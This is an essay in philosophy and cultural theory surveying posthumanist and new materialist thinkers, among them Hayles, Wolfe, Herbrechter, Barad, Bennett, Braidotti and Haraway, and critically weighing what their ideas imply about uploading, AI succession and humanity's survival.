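N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who also trained as a chemist, wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), one of the founding books of academic posthumanism, in reaction to Hans Moravec. In it she recalls enjoying the robots in his *Mind Children* until she came to a passage about moving a human mind into a computer. In the passage, a robot surgeon reads a patient's brain layer by layer, removing each layer as it goes, and passes the information to a computer. When the skull is empty, the patient wakes up in the computer with his consciousness exactly as it was. Hayles found Moravec's dream a nightmare, and wondered how an obviously intelligent man could believe that a mind would survive such a move unchanged.

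Hayles objects that Moravec, like the humanists, misunderstands what a mind is. She does not argue that humans are special, nor does she want to rescue the rational, self-governing individual of liberal humanism, a figure she considers "deeply entwined with projects of domination and oppression".

### How information lost its body

Most of the book is a history of cybernetics. In the 1940s and early 1950s, the Macy Foundation paid for a series of conferences at which mathematicians, engineers and brain scientists tried to build a single theory of communication and control for animals, humans and machines. Hayles thinks that, in the process, they and their successors came to treat information as separate from any body.

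It began with a good piece of engineering. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories defined information in terms of probability. In his theory, a message that had probability p of being chosen carries this many bits:

I = −log₂ p

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit because each outcome has a probability of one half. This is true whether someone writes the result on paper or sends it by telegraph, and whether the toss decides who washes up or who goes to prison. Because Shannon's formula leaves out both the medium and the meaning, he could prove theorems that hold for every kind of channel.

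The British researcher Donald MacKay proposed instead to define information by the change it makes in the mind of the person who receives it. On his definition, news of a cancelled train would be more informative to someone on the platform than to someone at home in bed. But nobody could measure such changes, and engineers needed a quantity they could calculate, so they adopted Shannon's definition. Shannon often warned that it applied only to certain technical situations.

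In Hayles's account, others then turned a useful abstraction into a claim about reality. In what she calls the "Platonic backhand", a theorist simplifies a messy world into a pattern, as any theorist must, but then treats the pattern as the original and the world as a blurred copy of it. The "Platonic forehand" goes the other way and needs a computer. A programmer runs a few simple rules until something complicated appears, and regards the result as a world of its own. Some artificial life researchers have claimed that their programs are literally alive, on the grounds that the programs have the form of life.

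Scientists also described people in terms of information. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch modelled nerve cells as devices that process information, and in the 1950s Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, suggested that one could in theory telegraph a human being. Alan Turing had already proposed his test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and tries to tell the human from the machine. Hayles compares the test to a magic trick, where the audience accepts the crucial assumption before it watches closely. Once Turing had put the bodies in another room, intelligence could only be a matter of handling symbols. Turing wanted to show that a machine could think, and Moravec went further by trying to show that it could hold a particular person's consciousness.

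Hayles's history shows that people chose this view of information, often for practical reasons, and that some of their colleagues objected at the time, but it doesn't show that the view is false. MacKay may have lost the argument because he lacked a measuring instrument, but he could still have been wrong.

### The posthuman view and what Hayles wants from it

Hayles lists four assumptions of what she calls the posthuman view, and says the list is not a strict definition. People who hold the view think that the pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it, so they see having a biological body as an accident of history. They regard consciousness as a late and minor product of evolution that is wrongly taken to be the whole of the mind. They think of the body as the first prosthesis a person learns to use, so replacing parts of it continues a process that began before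 birth. Finally, and most importantly for Hayles, they describe human beings as able to join seamlessly with intelligent machines.

A person can be posthuman in this sense without an implant. Hayles reports that she had begun to describe being tired but needing groceries as a disagreement between her "sleep agent" and her "food agent". She had started to think of herself as a collection of processes, and she rather liked it. She agrees that consciousness is a smaller part of the mind than philosophers used to suppose, but she wants to get rid of the assumption about bodies.

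Hayles traces that assumption back to liberal humanism. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson described the liberal individual as the owner of his own person. Someone who owns his body, Hayles points out, must be something other than his body. That separation helped humanists claim that the rational subject was universal, with no particular sex or race. When Moravec imagines "you" choosing to transfer yourself to a computer and live forever, he still treats the body as property that its owner can exchange for something better. Hayles therefore thinks Moravec extends the liberal subject, even though he appears to abandon it.

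Hayles also knew that some cyberneticians welcomed succession. McCulloch said in his old age that man was about the nastiest of the animals, and that if machines could have more fun than people, he saw no reason why they shouldn't take over and enslave us. If this is what the posthuman means, Hayles asks, "why shouldn't it be resisted?" She answers that it can also mean what she wants it to mean, someone who uses information technology without dreaming of unlimited power or immortality, and who "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being". Such a person knows that her body will die and that it depends on a material world she doesn't control.

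Hayles's view that people should accept their mortality doesn't imply that the species should accept extinction, though a successionist might argue that it does. A grandmother can be at peace with her own death and still care very much whether her grandchildren live. Hayles ends the book by calling for versions of the posthuman that favour the long-range survival of humans and of other forms of life, "biological and artificial".

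### What embodiment shows about uploading

Hayles is right that information always needs a medium, but Moravec could agree, since the computer is the medium for his patient's mind after the operation. He thinks a mind would survive this move, as a song survives the move from a vinyl record to a phone. Hayles therefore needs the stronger claim that a mind, unlike a song, would not survive the move, because what a mind is depends on its body.

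Her main reason is evolutionary. The human body is the product of a very long history that intelligent machines don't share, and she thinks it naive to suppose that this history doesn't affect what people think and do at every level. In a later interview, Damiani's *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she gives the example of breath. People, unlike language models, learn to speak by fitting words to their breathing, and a reader who wants to understand a poem has to sound it, at least silently.

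Suppose a woman has always felt dread as a tightness in her stomach. A copy of her brain alone would receive no signals from a stomach, so dread would presumably feel different to it, if it felt like anything. An engineer could simulate the stomach too, then the lungs, the hormones and whatever else turned out to matter. With each addition he would concede to Hayles that the brain alone doesn't contain the whole person. But if he completed the list, nothing in her argument would prove that the simulated woman lacked a mind or was someone else. Hayles has shown that Moravec had no right to assume his patient would wake up unchanged, which is a serious problem for anyone considering the procedure, but she hasn't shown that uploading is impossible.

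An AI that nobody claims to have copied from a person doesn't have to preserve anyone's identity, and it has a body of sorts, made up of chips, power lines, cooling systems and perhaps cameras or robotic arms. Hayles accepts this. She writes that embodiment does not establish a distinction between "humans who can think and machines which cannot", only that different bodies think differently. The kind of successor Richard Sutton expects, an independent machine that outcompetes people, could fit everything she says about embodiment and still take over.

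Her argument weakens the consoling idea, held by the AI researcher on the hotel balcony in New York, that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human writing. If the character of thought depends on the thinker's body, such machines would have the writing without the kind of life that produced it. They might be admirable, but it would be a stretch to call them a continuation of humanity.

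### Wolfe: transhumanism as more humanism

Cary Wolfe, who came to posthumanism from the study of animals, made the connection between humanism and transhumanism into a general thesis. In *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), he argues that transhumanism is an intensification of humanism. In the humanist tradition he describes, people become fully human by using reason to rise above their animal origins and their bodies. Transhumanists keep that ambition but change the method. Earlier philosophers hoped that education would free the mind from appetite, whereas transhumanists hope to use technology to free it from the body altogether. Transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom themselves claim descent from the Renaissance and the Enlightenment.

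Wolfe shares Hayles's objection to fantasies of disembodiment, but he thinks her use of "posthuman" ties the word too closely to those fantasies. He prefers to call his position posthumanist. He wants people to keep their bodies and give up a picture of the human in which the animal body is an embarrassment.

In *Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter makes much the same charge when he calls transhumanism a "hyperhumanism". He adds that it has religious roots. Christian, Neoplatonic and Cartesian thinkers separated mortal flesh from an immortal soul, and he regards the uploaded mind as the latest form of that soul.

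The thesis fits Moravec well but others less so. A transhumanist who wants a cure for arthritis and a longer life isn't trying to escape her animal body. Nick Land doesn't fit at all, since his philosophy leaves no rational subject to liberate. Wolfe's description of humanism is also selective. Humanists believed in the equal worth of persons as well as the rule of reason, and someone who would let most people die so that a superior mind could flourish has abandoned the belief in equal worth.

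A view's humanist origins also don't make it false. Wolfe's thesis is most useful against people who present the replacement of humanity by AI as the end of human vanity. Someone who ranks beings by intelligence and puts AI at the top is still ranking them as humanists did, but with humans lower.

### Cognition without consciousness

Hayles spent the next two decades trying to describe minds without ranking them. In the prologue to *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), she kept her commitment to embodiment but said that conditions now required analyses that "go beyond a binary view". Her latest book, *Bacteria to AI* (2025), is the most ambitious result. She says its main purpose is to criticise the belief that humans are the dominant species because of their superior cognition. She thinks people infer from this belief that they are entitled to use up the Earth's resources, and she blames it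 for much of the ecological crisis.

Hayles first separates cognition from consciousness. A woman eating dinner while she argues about politics doesn't think about how to sit in her chair or bring the fork to her mouth. Hayles calls the process that handles these tasks nonconscious cognition. She told Damiani that it works faster than consciousness and can make sense of information too noisy for consciousness to use. It passes some of what it detects to consciousness, and a signal that gets no conscious attention dies out after about half a second. Freud thought the unconscious was made of repressed thoughts, whereas nonconscious cognition evolved before consciousness and still does most of our cognitive processing.

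If cognition doesn't require consciousness, many more things can have it. For Hayles, an organism is cognitive if it takes in information from its surroundings, interprets it and acts on it. She thinks all living things do this, including plants and bacteria. Catherine Bowden's BSLS review, *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, describes Hayles's example of gene editing. When a virus attacks, some bacteria copy pieces of its DNA into their own and later use the copies to recognise and destroy the same virus. Scientists turned this defence into the editing technique CRISPR-Cas9, which doctors have used to treat sickle cell anaemia. Hayles wants readers to see this as a collaboration that neither the scientists nor the bacteria could have managed alone, although most people would credit the scientists and regard the bacteria as their tool.

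"Interpret" may be too strong a word for what the bacteria do. A thermostat also takes in information and acts on it, but few people would say that it interprets the cold. Hayles treats cognition as a spectrum, so she could place the thermostat at the very bottom, but then calling something cognitive would tell us little about it. The bacteria example does support her more modest point that useful and complicated problem-solving happens without anyone being aware of it.

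Hayles sets these different kinds of cognition side by side in what she calls the integrated cognitive framework. It relies on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term "umwelt", meaning the world as a given organism can sense it and act in it. His best-known example was the tick, which waits on a twig for the smell of a mammal's skin and then for warmth. A hiker walking past sees colours that don't exist for the tick, but misses most of what her dog can smell. Hayles extends the idea to machines, whose worlds depend on what they can detect and compute. She says that no species, including humans, perceives reality as it is in itself.

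A language model's world consists largely of relations among words. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), Hayles argues that a model creates meaning by building up a vast number of these relations. She borrows an example from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in which a model learns that "king" stands to "queen" roughly as "man" stands to "woman". Her opponents object that words get their meaning from things, so a system that has never touched a tree can't know what "tree" means. Hayles answers that nobody has touched democracy either, and that people learn such words mostly through other words. She accepts that the model's lack of a body limits the kind of meaning it can make.

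Some of her evidence about AI is already out of date. Bowden found the discussion of GPT-3 "slightly dated", and Hayles told Damiani that parts of the book were obsolete. Her example of a problem an AI can't solve, working out the height of a small stack of coins, is now a routine calculation for a language model. Her framework still holds because it doesn't depend on a list of things machines can't do.

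The last piece is the cognitive assemblage, Hayles's name for a group of humans, other organisms and machines through which information and meanings circulate. She had already given an example in 1999, from Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on navy ships. When the steering failed on one vessel, the navigators worked out their position with charts and pocket calculators. They settled into an efficient division of labour, and Hutchins concluded that the group had found the solution before any of its members knew what it was. Hayles thinks much of modern life works this way, with algorithms now among the participants. She considers it a disastrous mistake to suppose that only the humans in an assemblage have agency.

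Hayles's framework removes one premise that successionists often use. If every kind of cognition belongs to its own umwelt, there is no single scale on which AI could rank above humanity, and beating people at every test they set would not give a machine the right to replace them. But the framework helps much less when the interests of different cognizers conflict. When someone with pneumonia takes antibiotics, she kills a great many bacteria, which the framework counts as cognizers, and almost everyone thinks she should. Cognition alone can't explain why. The explanation would probably have to include the patient's capacity to suffer and her plans for the future, but Hayles deliberately built the framework around cognition instead.

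The idea of an assemblage has a similar gap. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still part of an assemblage, just as the ship's navigators were. Agency may be spread over many participants in both cases, but that doesn't distinguish them. To find out whether people have been displaced, we need to know who can overrule whom.

### Why Hayles keeps the individual

Hayles explicitly rejects the idea that there are no individuals to replace, which talk of assemblages could suggest. She accepts the biological evidence that every human being is a holobiont, an organism together with the microbes that live in and on it, and that gut bacteria may influence a person's decisions. But she told The Good Robot that a view on which the boundaries of the individual disappear "can't hold up for more than two seconds". Humans, porpoises, weasels and parrots all act as individuals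 and make decisions, which according to Hayles are "universally in favor of continuing their existence". Without that, she says, someone would have to rewrite the whole theory of evolution.

Hayles finds a model for this in systems theory. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that no information enters an organism from outside, and that the environment can only trigger changes the organism makes by its own rules. Hayles thinks this forces its defenders into convoluted explanations because they have to give up ordinary causes. She prefers the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's revision, called operational closure, in which a system can take in any amount of information but processes it in its own terms. For example, a doctor listens to a patient's long story about a bad month and sorts it into anaemia, heart trouble or another category he knows. He is open to what she tells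 him but remains distinct from her, just as an individual can be full of microbes and surrounded by software and remain distinct from both.

She gave Damiani the example of Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Anna's microbes gain nothing by dying with her, so Hayles concludes that Anna must have decided as an individual. The example supports the point about individuality, but it is awkward for Hayles's claim that individuals always decide in favour of continuing to exist. She needed to claim only that they nearly always do, and she admits in passing that the evolutionary story has complications, since animals sometimes favour their relatives.

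The fact that organisms strive to survive isn't enough for an argument against AI succession. It doesn't by itself show that others ought to let them survive, just as the universe's supposed drive towards intelligence doesn't show that people ought to help it along. But it does establish that there are beings with something to lose, so a defender of replacement can't say that humanity was only ever a temporary arrangement of flows and that rearranging them harms nobody.

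The return of the individual goes with a kinder view of liberal humanism. In 1999 Hayles wrote that she did not mourn the passing of the liberal subject. She now says that liberal humanism liberated some people, since a wage labourer was better off than a serf, although she adds that others suffered for it through slavery and plantation labour. She wants to keep its unashamed advocacy of human beings in a form that does less harm to everything else. To show that humans are distinctive, she observes that no other species can write a symphony, prove a theorem or send a rocket to the moon. This list distinguishes humans from other species, but AI systems now compose music and write proofs too. Their achievements don't weaken anyone's claim to live, but they do suggest that the claim shouldn't be based on achievements.

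### Herbrechter on AI and human survival

By 2026, Stefan Herbrechter was defending human beings more bluntly than Hayles or Wolfe. In his view, a critical posthumanist should not be radically antihumanist, "and certainly not antihuman; only antianthropocentric". On AI, he writes that "we need to work for AI to assist us", not to ensure that it can replace us. He is warier of technology than Hayles and recommends starting from scepticism. But he shares her view that a person's ties to other beings don't cancel the individual body and the life that "experiences itself as such".

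He gives several reasons, and they support different conclusions. One is about whether replacement is inevitable. He says that AI has no built-in desire to come alive or take over, and that the danger exists because certain people and companies want it to go that way, whether for profit or because they find it cool. This is a good reason to think that people can resist replacement, although a system could also become dangerous in ways that nobody wanted. It leaves open whether resisting would be right.

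Another reason is dependence. Herbrechter thinks that each time people accept that AI has become as good as they are at something, they give up a piece of themselves and become more dependent. He describes AI as still "pretty stupid" and unlikely ever to replace humans unless they let it by becoming more like machines. Calling AI stupid was hard to defend in 2026, but the worry about dependence is stronger if AI is clever, since people have more reason to hand things over to a system that works. Herbrechter bases the worry on Immanuel Kant's idea of "self-inflicted immaturity", the condition of people who can think for themselves but let others do it for them. This is a thoroughly humanist argument, which is surprising from a critical posthumanist, but it is consistent with his position because he says he is criticising humanism's exclusiveness and hubris, not its moral achievements. It does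 mean that his case for keeping AI in an assisting role depends partly on the value of autonomy.

Herbrechter's argument from mortality is closer to Hayles's. Every living body decays, and he thinks this shared mortality should motivate solidarity with as many forms of life as possible. He would "possibly" extend that solidarity to technological life forms, provided that nobody places them above the rest of biodiversity. This requirement is sensible, and it would rule out Daniel Faggella's worthy successor, which is supposed to surpass humanity in moral value. But successionists think some machines belong above the rest, so Herbrechter would need to explain why they couldn't.

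Herbrechter describes two responses to the environmental crisis that he considers equally nihilistic. Some people want to withdraw from the world as far as possible and consume nothing, and others want to speed up the collapse and start again, perhaps on another planet. He objects that both groups reject the existing world, with its pain and injustice but also "its beauty, vulnerability and care". He holds that humans, having done so much of the damage, have a special responsibility to act in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, which they can't do if they have argued themselves out of existence.

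This responsibility explains why humans shouldn't walk away now, but it's less clear that it explains why they should still be here in a thousand years. If people ought to stay because there is a mess to clear up, they lose that reason once the mess is gone or an AI proves better at clearing it. Herbrechter treats as hype the view that humans should hand over power to AI for their own good and the planet's. He could answer that human interests count too, and that caring for a world includes caring for the people in it. But that answer relies less on responsibility than on the belief that human lives are worth continuing for the sake of those who live them, which he assumes throughout and never argues for.

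He may think that it needs no argument, and most readers will agree, but he admits that his theory doesn't supply one. He writes that critical posthumanism has two main pillars, the criticism of anthropocentrism and the idea that human beings exist in relation to nonhumans of every kind, and that both "can lead to very different forms of politics".

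## New materialism and companion species: Barad, Bennett, Braidotti and Haraway

New materialism starts from Herbrechter's second pillar, the idea that human beings exist in relation to nonhumans. It is a family of theories, most of them published since about 2000. Its supporters regard matter as active and think that agency, the power to make things happen, extends across humans and nonhumans. They often speak of entanglement, meaning that people, other organisms and technologies form one another through their relations and do not start out as separate units. If they are right, "humanity" and "AI" may not be separate parties, one of which could replace the other. Theorists disagree about whether that makes replacement impossible, harmless or merely harder to describe.

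### Barad: relations before things

Karen Barad, a theoretical physicist who became a feminist philosopher, thinks that separate things come out of relations, and calls this "intra-action". As Barad explains in the interview *Intra-actions*, the usual word, "interaction", implies that things exist first and then affect one another. Barad thinks most people imagine the world this way, as if things were billiard balls lying on a table before they collide.

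Barad's main example in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003) comes from quantum physics. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright and dark bands on a screen, as waves would. If an experimenter changes the equipment to record which slit each photon (a particle of light) goes through, the bands disappear. Barad follows the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in holding that light is neither a wave nor a stream of particles by itself, but behaves like a wave in one arrangement of equipment and like particles in the other. Bohr likewise thought that a particle has no definite position or momentum apart from the equipment used to measure it. Measuring position requires a part that is fixed in place, while measuring momentum requires a part that can move, so the same part can't do both at once. Barad concludes that "relata do not preexist relations", where relata are the things that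 stand in a relation.

Barad applies this well beyond the laboratory, using the example of the ultrasound scan in a 1998 essay. Barad argues that the scanner and the clinic help to produce the foetus as a separate patient, whereas the usual view is that the scanner reveals a foetus that was there all along. A doctor may then set this patient's interests against the woman's. Barad calls this kind of division an "agential cut". People also draw the line between human and nonhuman through such cuts, each of which excludes something.

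Barad's claim doesn't follow from the physics. In the pilot-wave theory that David Bohm published in 1952, every particle has a definite position whether or not anyone measures it, and the theory predicts the same bands. The ultrasound example is persuasive about the category of "patient", but the foetus was growing before anyone scanned it. The claim seems safest when limited to categories that people then build into clinics, laws and machines.

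Successionists talk as if humanity and its successor were separate, finished products. Barad would ask who drew the line between them and what it leaves out. A company that presents its model's answers as machine intelligence, without mentioning the people it paid to write and grade examples, has already made what Barad calls a cut. Replacing humanity with AI would redraw the same line on a much larger scale.

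Barad offers no argument that humans should last. Barad does say in the 2003 paper that the future is "radically open", which counts against Richard Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable. Barad also says that people have a responsibility to contest "what matters and what is excluded from mattering", but an advocate for machines could quote that line in favour of AI. A better argument for human survival can be made in Barad's terms, although Barad doesn't make it. The paper describes the boundary of the human as always open to dispute, and human extinction would end that dispute permanently, because the excluded party could no longer object. This argument is weaker against a succession that left people alive and free to object.

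### Bennett and the power grid

In *Vibrant Matter*, the political theorist Jane Bennett (2010) describes seeing a work glove, a mat of pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick at a storm drain in Baltimore. She knew they were litter, but they held her attention in a way she couldn't attribute to her own thoughts alone. She calls the ability of such objects to produce effects "thing-power". Since things rarely act alone, she is more interested in assemblages, a term she takes from Deleuze and Guattari and uses for loose groups of very different elements that work together without any one of them controlling the rest.

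Bennett's main example is the blackout of August 2003, which affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada. She explains that lamps and hairdryers run on active power, while the motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also need reactive power, which does no work itself but maintains the voltage the whole system depends on. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. After Congress changed the law in 1992, companies could buy electricity in one region and sell it in another, and the heavier traffic on the lines used up more reactive power. Generating companies could have supplied more of it, but that would have left them with less power to sell.

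Then several generators in Ohio and Michigan went offline for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of current elsewhere. A brush fire burned one line, and others touched trees. Each loss put more strain on the remaining lines. Within one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie shut down. Power flowing along the lake's southern shore reversed and ran in a giant loop through Pennsylvania, New York, Ontario and Michigan. More than a hundred power plants went down, and when Bennett wrote, investigators still didn't understand why the cascade had stopped.

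Bennett concludes that the assemblage acted. Her list of participants includes electrons, trees, wire, computer programs, profit motives and legislation, and she thinks none of them controlled the outcome. She writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". This goes too far, since current divides among the available lines in proportions that engineers can calculate from physical laws. Its path can still surprise people. In one case she mentions, a third of the power sent from the Pacific Northwest to Utah flowed through Southern California, far from any path in the contract. *Vibrant Matter by Jane Bennett*, a review in *Society and Space*, complains that her examples illustrate her theory without building a case for it. That is fair here, because the explanation of the blackout works equally well if electrons choose nothing. But she is right that anyone who looked only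 at human decisions would have missed how the grid failed.

Bennett explicitly stops short of concluding that people and electrons have equal standing, a conclusion that would leave humans with little to say against a successor. The blog post *half way house* (2010) quotes her statement that the political goal "is not the perfect equality of actants" (an actant is anything that acts). She wants more channels of communication among them. She explains that "my conatus will not let me 'horizontalize' the world completely". *Conatus* is the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's word for the effort each thing makes to go on existing, and Bennett, as a human being, takes the side of human beings.

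Ivakhiv, an environmental scholar who commented on the same lines, quotes another blogger's complaint that this is a familiar move, "Deontology for humans, utilitarianism for everything else." People get firm rights, while the treatment of everything else depends on weighing harms and benefits. The complaint is justified if Bennett intends her *conatus* as a general principle, because Spinoza thought every body had one, even a falling stone. An AI that tried to keep itself running would have one too. If she is stating a loyalty, she has less to defend. Parents who rescue their own child from a fire before a stranger's don't have to prove that their child ranks higher. But an appeal to loyalty can't persuade someone who doesn't feel it, and the researcher on the hotel balcony in New York evidently didn't feel it.

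Bennett also considers the fear that people will treat one another as mere things if philosophers stop insisting on the difference between persons and things. She concedes that this division has sometimes prevented suffering, but adds that it has also meant treating the rest of nature as equipment, which may harm people in the long run. She also says that Immanuel Kant's rule, never to treat a person merely as a means, has a poor record of preventing cruelty. She would rather raise the status of all matter. People who are denied recognition as full persons would then still have some protection, because even things would deserve care.

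The point about Kant's record is weak. People constantly break his rule, but they also steal, and that isn't evidence that theft is acceptable. A higher minimum for everything also doesn't settle conflicts. If a data centre and a town need the same water, someone has to decide which matters more. Bennett's assemblages change their membership and have a limited life span, so her theory gives no reason for alarm if a society's human members gradually drop out. Any alarm would have to come from her loyalty to people, which isn't part of the theory.

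### Braidotti on AI and corporate power

Rosi Braidotti also builds on Spinoza, whom she reads through Deleuze. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2019) distinguishes morality, which deals with rules, from ethics, which deals with power. Power can be *potestas*, which traps people, or *potentia*, which makes them capable of more. Suppose a translation program lets a refugee nurse talk to her patients in a Dutch hospital, and a border agency uses the same program to search asylum seekers' messages for grounds to reject them. Braidotti would ask what the program enables each person to do and whom it traps, whereas a moralist might ask whether either user broke a rule.

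In *Intelligence, Affirmative Ethics and the Anti-Fascist Life*, Braidotti (2025) describes her affirmative ethics as working through pain, anger and fear until one understands where they come from and can turn them into something else. She expects people to do this together and to remain accountable for what they do. Nick Land used Deleuze to dissolve the human subject into capital, whereas Braidotti uses him to imagine new collective subjects, partly nonhuman, who could resist capital. She insists on keeping a subject, against theorists such as Bruno Latour, who in her view do without one altogether.

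Braidotti's most direct statement on AI is a short essay, *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025). She writes as someone who loves technology and is "all in favour of posthuman transformation", but she objects to the people in charge of it. She describes an alliance between President Trump and the owners of technology companies, Elon Musk above all, and calls their project a transhumanist "delirium". In her account, these transhumanists prefer to "enhance, redesign, and replace—the faster and sooner, the better", and they look to a distant future in space while neglecting the damage to the Earth and the question of who will profit.

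Braidotti also worries that AI systems trained on data in which some groups hardly appear may treat anyone who differs from the dominant pattern as an error. This matters most when governments use such systems to guard borders or to pick out suspects for drones. Talk of a single "humanity" that AI will improve hides these differences. She is just as suspicious of those who would protect that single humanity from AI. She says that a general appeal to "the defence of humanity" "does not cut it for me", and wants to know whose humanity they are defending.

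Braidotti's remedies are fairly conventional. She wants consultation and democratic accountability, regulation "along the lines proposed by the European Commission", and alternative systems that communities can run on open, decentralised networks. Her support for the Commission's approach is a little awkward, since the European Union describes its aim as "human-centric" AI, and in 2019 she had called it incoherent to analyse the world as a posthumanist and then fall back on humanist norms. She could reply that her complaint was about people who ignored power, and that regulation is a way to limit power. That seems a good reply, but it suggests that it is harder to write laws without putting humans at the centre than her theory allows.

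For Braidotti, then, replacement would be something a few rich people imposed on everyone else. She has reason to oppose it as things stand because the people affected have not agreed to it, the least powerful would probably lose first, and the project uses up the planet's resources. *Posthuman Affirmative Business Ethics*, an article that applies her ideas to companies, adds the more general principle that no body, human or nonhuman, is disposable.

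Most of these reasons concern how replacement would happen. Many of them would not apply to a successor built by a well-regulated cooperative on renewable energy. Braidotti's demand for participation is harder to meet, since nobody has proposed a way to consult eight billion people about their own replacement, let alone obtain their agreement. If everyone did agree, she would have to rely on her belief that living things should become capable of more, but successionists such as Daniel Faggella say they want this too. Braidotti could answer that the people who vanished would be capable of nothing. Claire Colebrook criticises Braidotti for crediting life in general with the virtues humanists used to claim for man.

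### Haraway from cyborgs to compost

Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist, published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in 1985. A cyborg is part organism and part machine, and she used it as an image of what people already were. Biologists had made it hard to draw a sharp line between humans and other animals. Machines had blurred the line between living things and things people build, and electronics had become so small that even the line between physical and nonphysical was uncertain. Some feminists of the time responded to military and industrial technology by appealing to nature and to women's closeness to it. Haraway, a socialist feminist, thought there was no innocent nature to return to, and she ended the essay by saying she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess.

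Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" calls cyborgs the "illegitimate offspring" of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, but adds that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. Haraway was thinking partly of the women who assembled electronics in Asian factories. They had no say over the industry, but they might still organise and put its products to other uses. The essay's argument does not require a new species to replace humans.

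By 2003, when she published *The Companion Species Manifesto*, Haraway had turned from cyborgs to dogs. She now treated cyborgs as junior members of a larger family of companion species, beings that have shaped one another over a long time. Her favourite example was agility training, in which a dog runs an obstacle course directed by a handler who may not touch it. The dog learns to read small movements of the handler's shoulders and feet, and the handler learns that the dog is responding to what she does, which may not be what she meant to do. Neither could have acquired these skills alone. Barad cites Haraway's path from primates to cyborgs to companion species as a model for questioning the boundary between human and nonhuman. The dog example is easier to accept than the two-slit experiment, because the dog and the handler plainly existed before they met and still changed each other.

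Haraway has refused the posthumanist label for years, though many people count her as a founder of posthumanism. In a 2006 interview she said she had stopped using the word "posthuman" because enthusiasts for technological enhancement could so easily adopt it to mean the next stage of evolution. In *When Species Meet* (2008) she added that urgent work remained to be done for people who still had to live with the categories of woman and human. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) she called herself a "compostist", and wrote that "we are all compost, not posthuman". The joke connects "human" with "humus", the part of soil that forms as dead plants and animals decay. Everything in a compost heap feeds something else, so the image has no place for a higher successor.

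The slogan of Haraway's 2016 book is "Make Kin Not Babies". She uses "kin" for those to whom one has lasting obligations, whether or not they share one's ancestry or species. Some Indigenous writers have asked whether machines can also be kin. Haraway hopes that the human population might be two or three billion after a couple of centuries, roughly what it was in the mid-twentieth century. The book ends with a story about five generations of people named Camille, beginning in 2025. Each new child has at least three parents, and the first Camille receives some genes from the monarch butterfly so that she will care about its survival. In the story, the human population rises to ten billion by 2100 and falls to three billion by 2425.

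Sophie Lewis, a feminist theorist who admired the cyborg essay, attacked the book in a 2017 review called "Cthulhu Plays No Role for Me". She accused Haraway of abandoning the struggle against capitalism for a misanthropic concern with human numbers, and linked this concern to the racist history of population control. Governments have sterilised poor and colonised women without their consent, so a feminist who says there should be billions fewer people can expect to be asked about this history.

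Haraway had anticipated part of the charge. In the notes to her book, she says that feminists have avoided the subject for fear of sliding back into racism and imperialism, and that this fear isn't a good enough reason. *Making Kin Not Population*, the collection she edited with Adele Clarke in 2018, opposes coercion and includes contributors who disagree with her. One of them, the historian Michelle Murphy, argues for giving up the concept of population. Haraway's figures don't require mass death. A fall from ten billion to three billion over 325 years is a decline of less than half a percent a year, about the rate at which Japan is shrinking now.

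The charge of misanthropy is too strong if it means that Haraway wants people to suffer or disappear. Lewis's objection to the slogan's target is more convincing. A slogan about babies directs attention to the wrong thing, because a child born in a poor country will add much less to environmental damage than one born in a rich country. Haraway's assurances about coercion don't address this objection.

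Her call for fewer births also differs from the voluntary withdrawal that some successionists might welcome, because she wants the remaining people to stay and look after damaged places with other species. She rejects both the faith that technology will rescue everyone and the despair of those who say it is too late. Replacement would mean abandoning one's companions. Her work also gives a reason to distrust replacement because Moravec describes the machines as children who inherit after their parents have gone, which is the old story of descent with women left out. Haraway wants people to care less about who will inherit from them and more about those they live with now.

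In Haraway's story, the monarch butterfly dies out despite everyone's efforts, and the fifth Camille takes on the task of speaking for the dead, so that the living remember what they have lost. A successionist could use this, since an AI could presumably do the same for humanity. But Haraway writes the scene as mourning for creatures that people tried to save, and a company that planned humanity's disappearance could hardly claim the same role.

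### Who is responsible when everything acts?

Alf Hornborg and Andreas Malm, two scholars at Lund University, think theories of this kind place too little blame on powerful people. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), Hornborg argues that critics can expose exploitative relations of power only if they distinguish subjects from objects. A machine has effects but no purposes of its own, and it is there to serve someone else's. He draws on Karl Marx's idea of fetishism, the mistake of crediting a product with powers that come from relations among people. For example, an investor may think his money grows by itself when other people's work makes it grow. According to Hornborg, posthumanists find the idea of fetishism condescending, while Marxists find it liberating.

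In a Spanish translation of *Objects don't have desires* (2021), Hornborg counts Barad, Bennett, Braidotti and Haraway among the "post-dualists". He grants that most post-dualists want to fight Western domination, but thinks they have picked a theory that works against their own aims.

Malm makes a similar case in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), where he reserves agency for beings that can form intentions. His earlier book *Fossil Capital* provides evidence for this view. British cotton manufacturers in the 1830s switched from water wheels to steam engines, although water was cheaper, because steam allowed them to build in towns, where they could easily find and replace workers. Coal supplied the heat, but the mill owners chose to use it. A history that treated coal and the mill owners as two actants among many would obscure that choice, which is the most important fact.

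Bennett's treatment of the blackout shows what they are worried about. The electricity company FirstEnergy, which owned one of the first plants to fail, wanted people to believe that nobody was to blame. Bennett notices the resemblance to her own theory and does not entirely reject the conclusion. She finds it "hard to assign the strongest or most punitive version of moral responsibility" to the company's directors, because she thinks no individual can bear full responsibility for effects that so many things produced. Yet the official investigation's final report, published in 2004, found that FirstEnergy had failed to cut back the trees near its lines. The trees took part in the blackout, as Bennett says, but only the company had a duty to keep them away from the lines.

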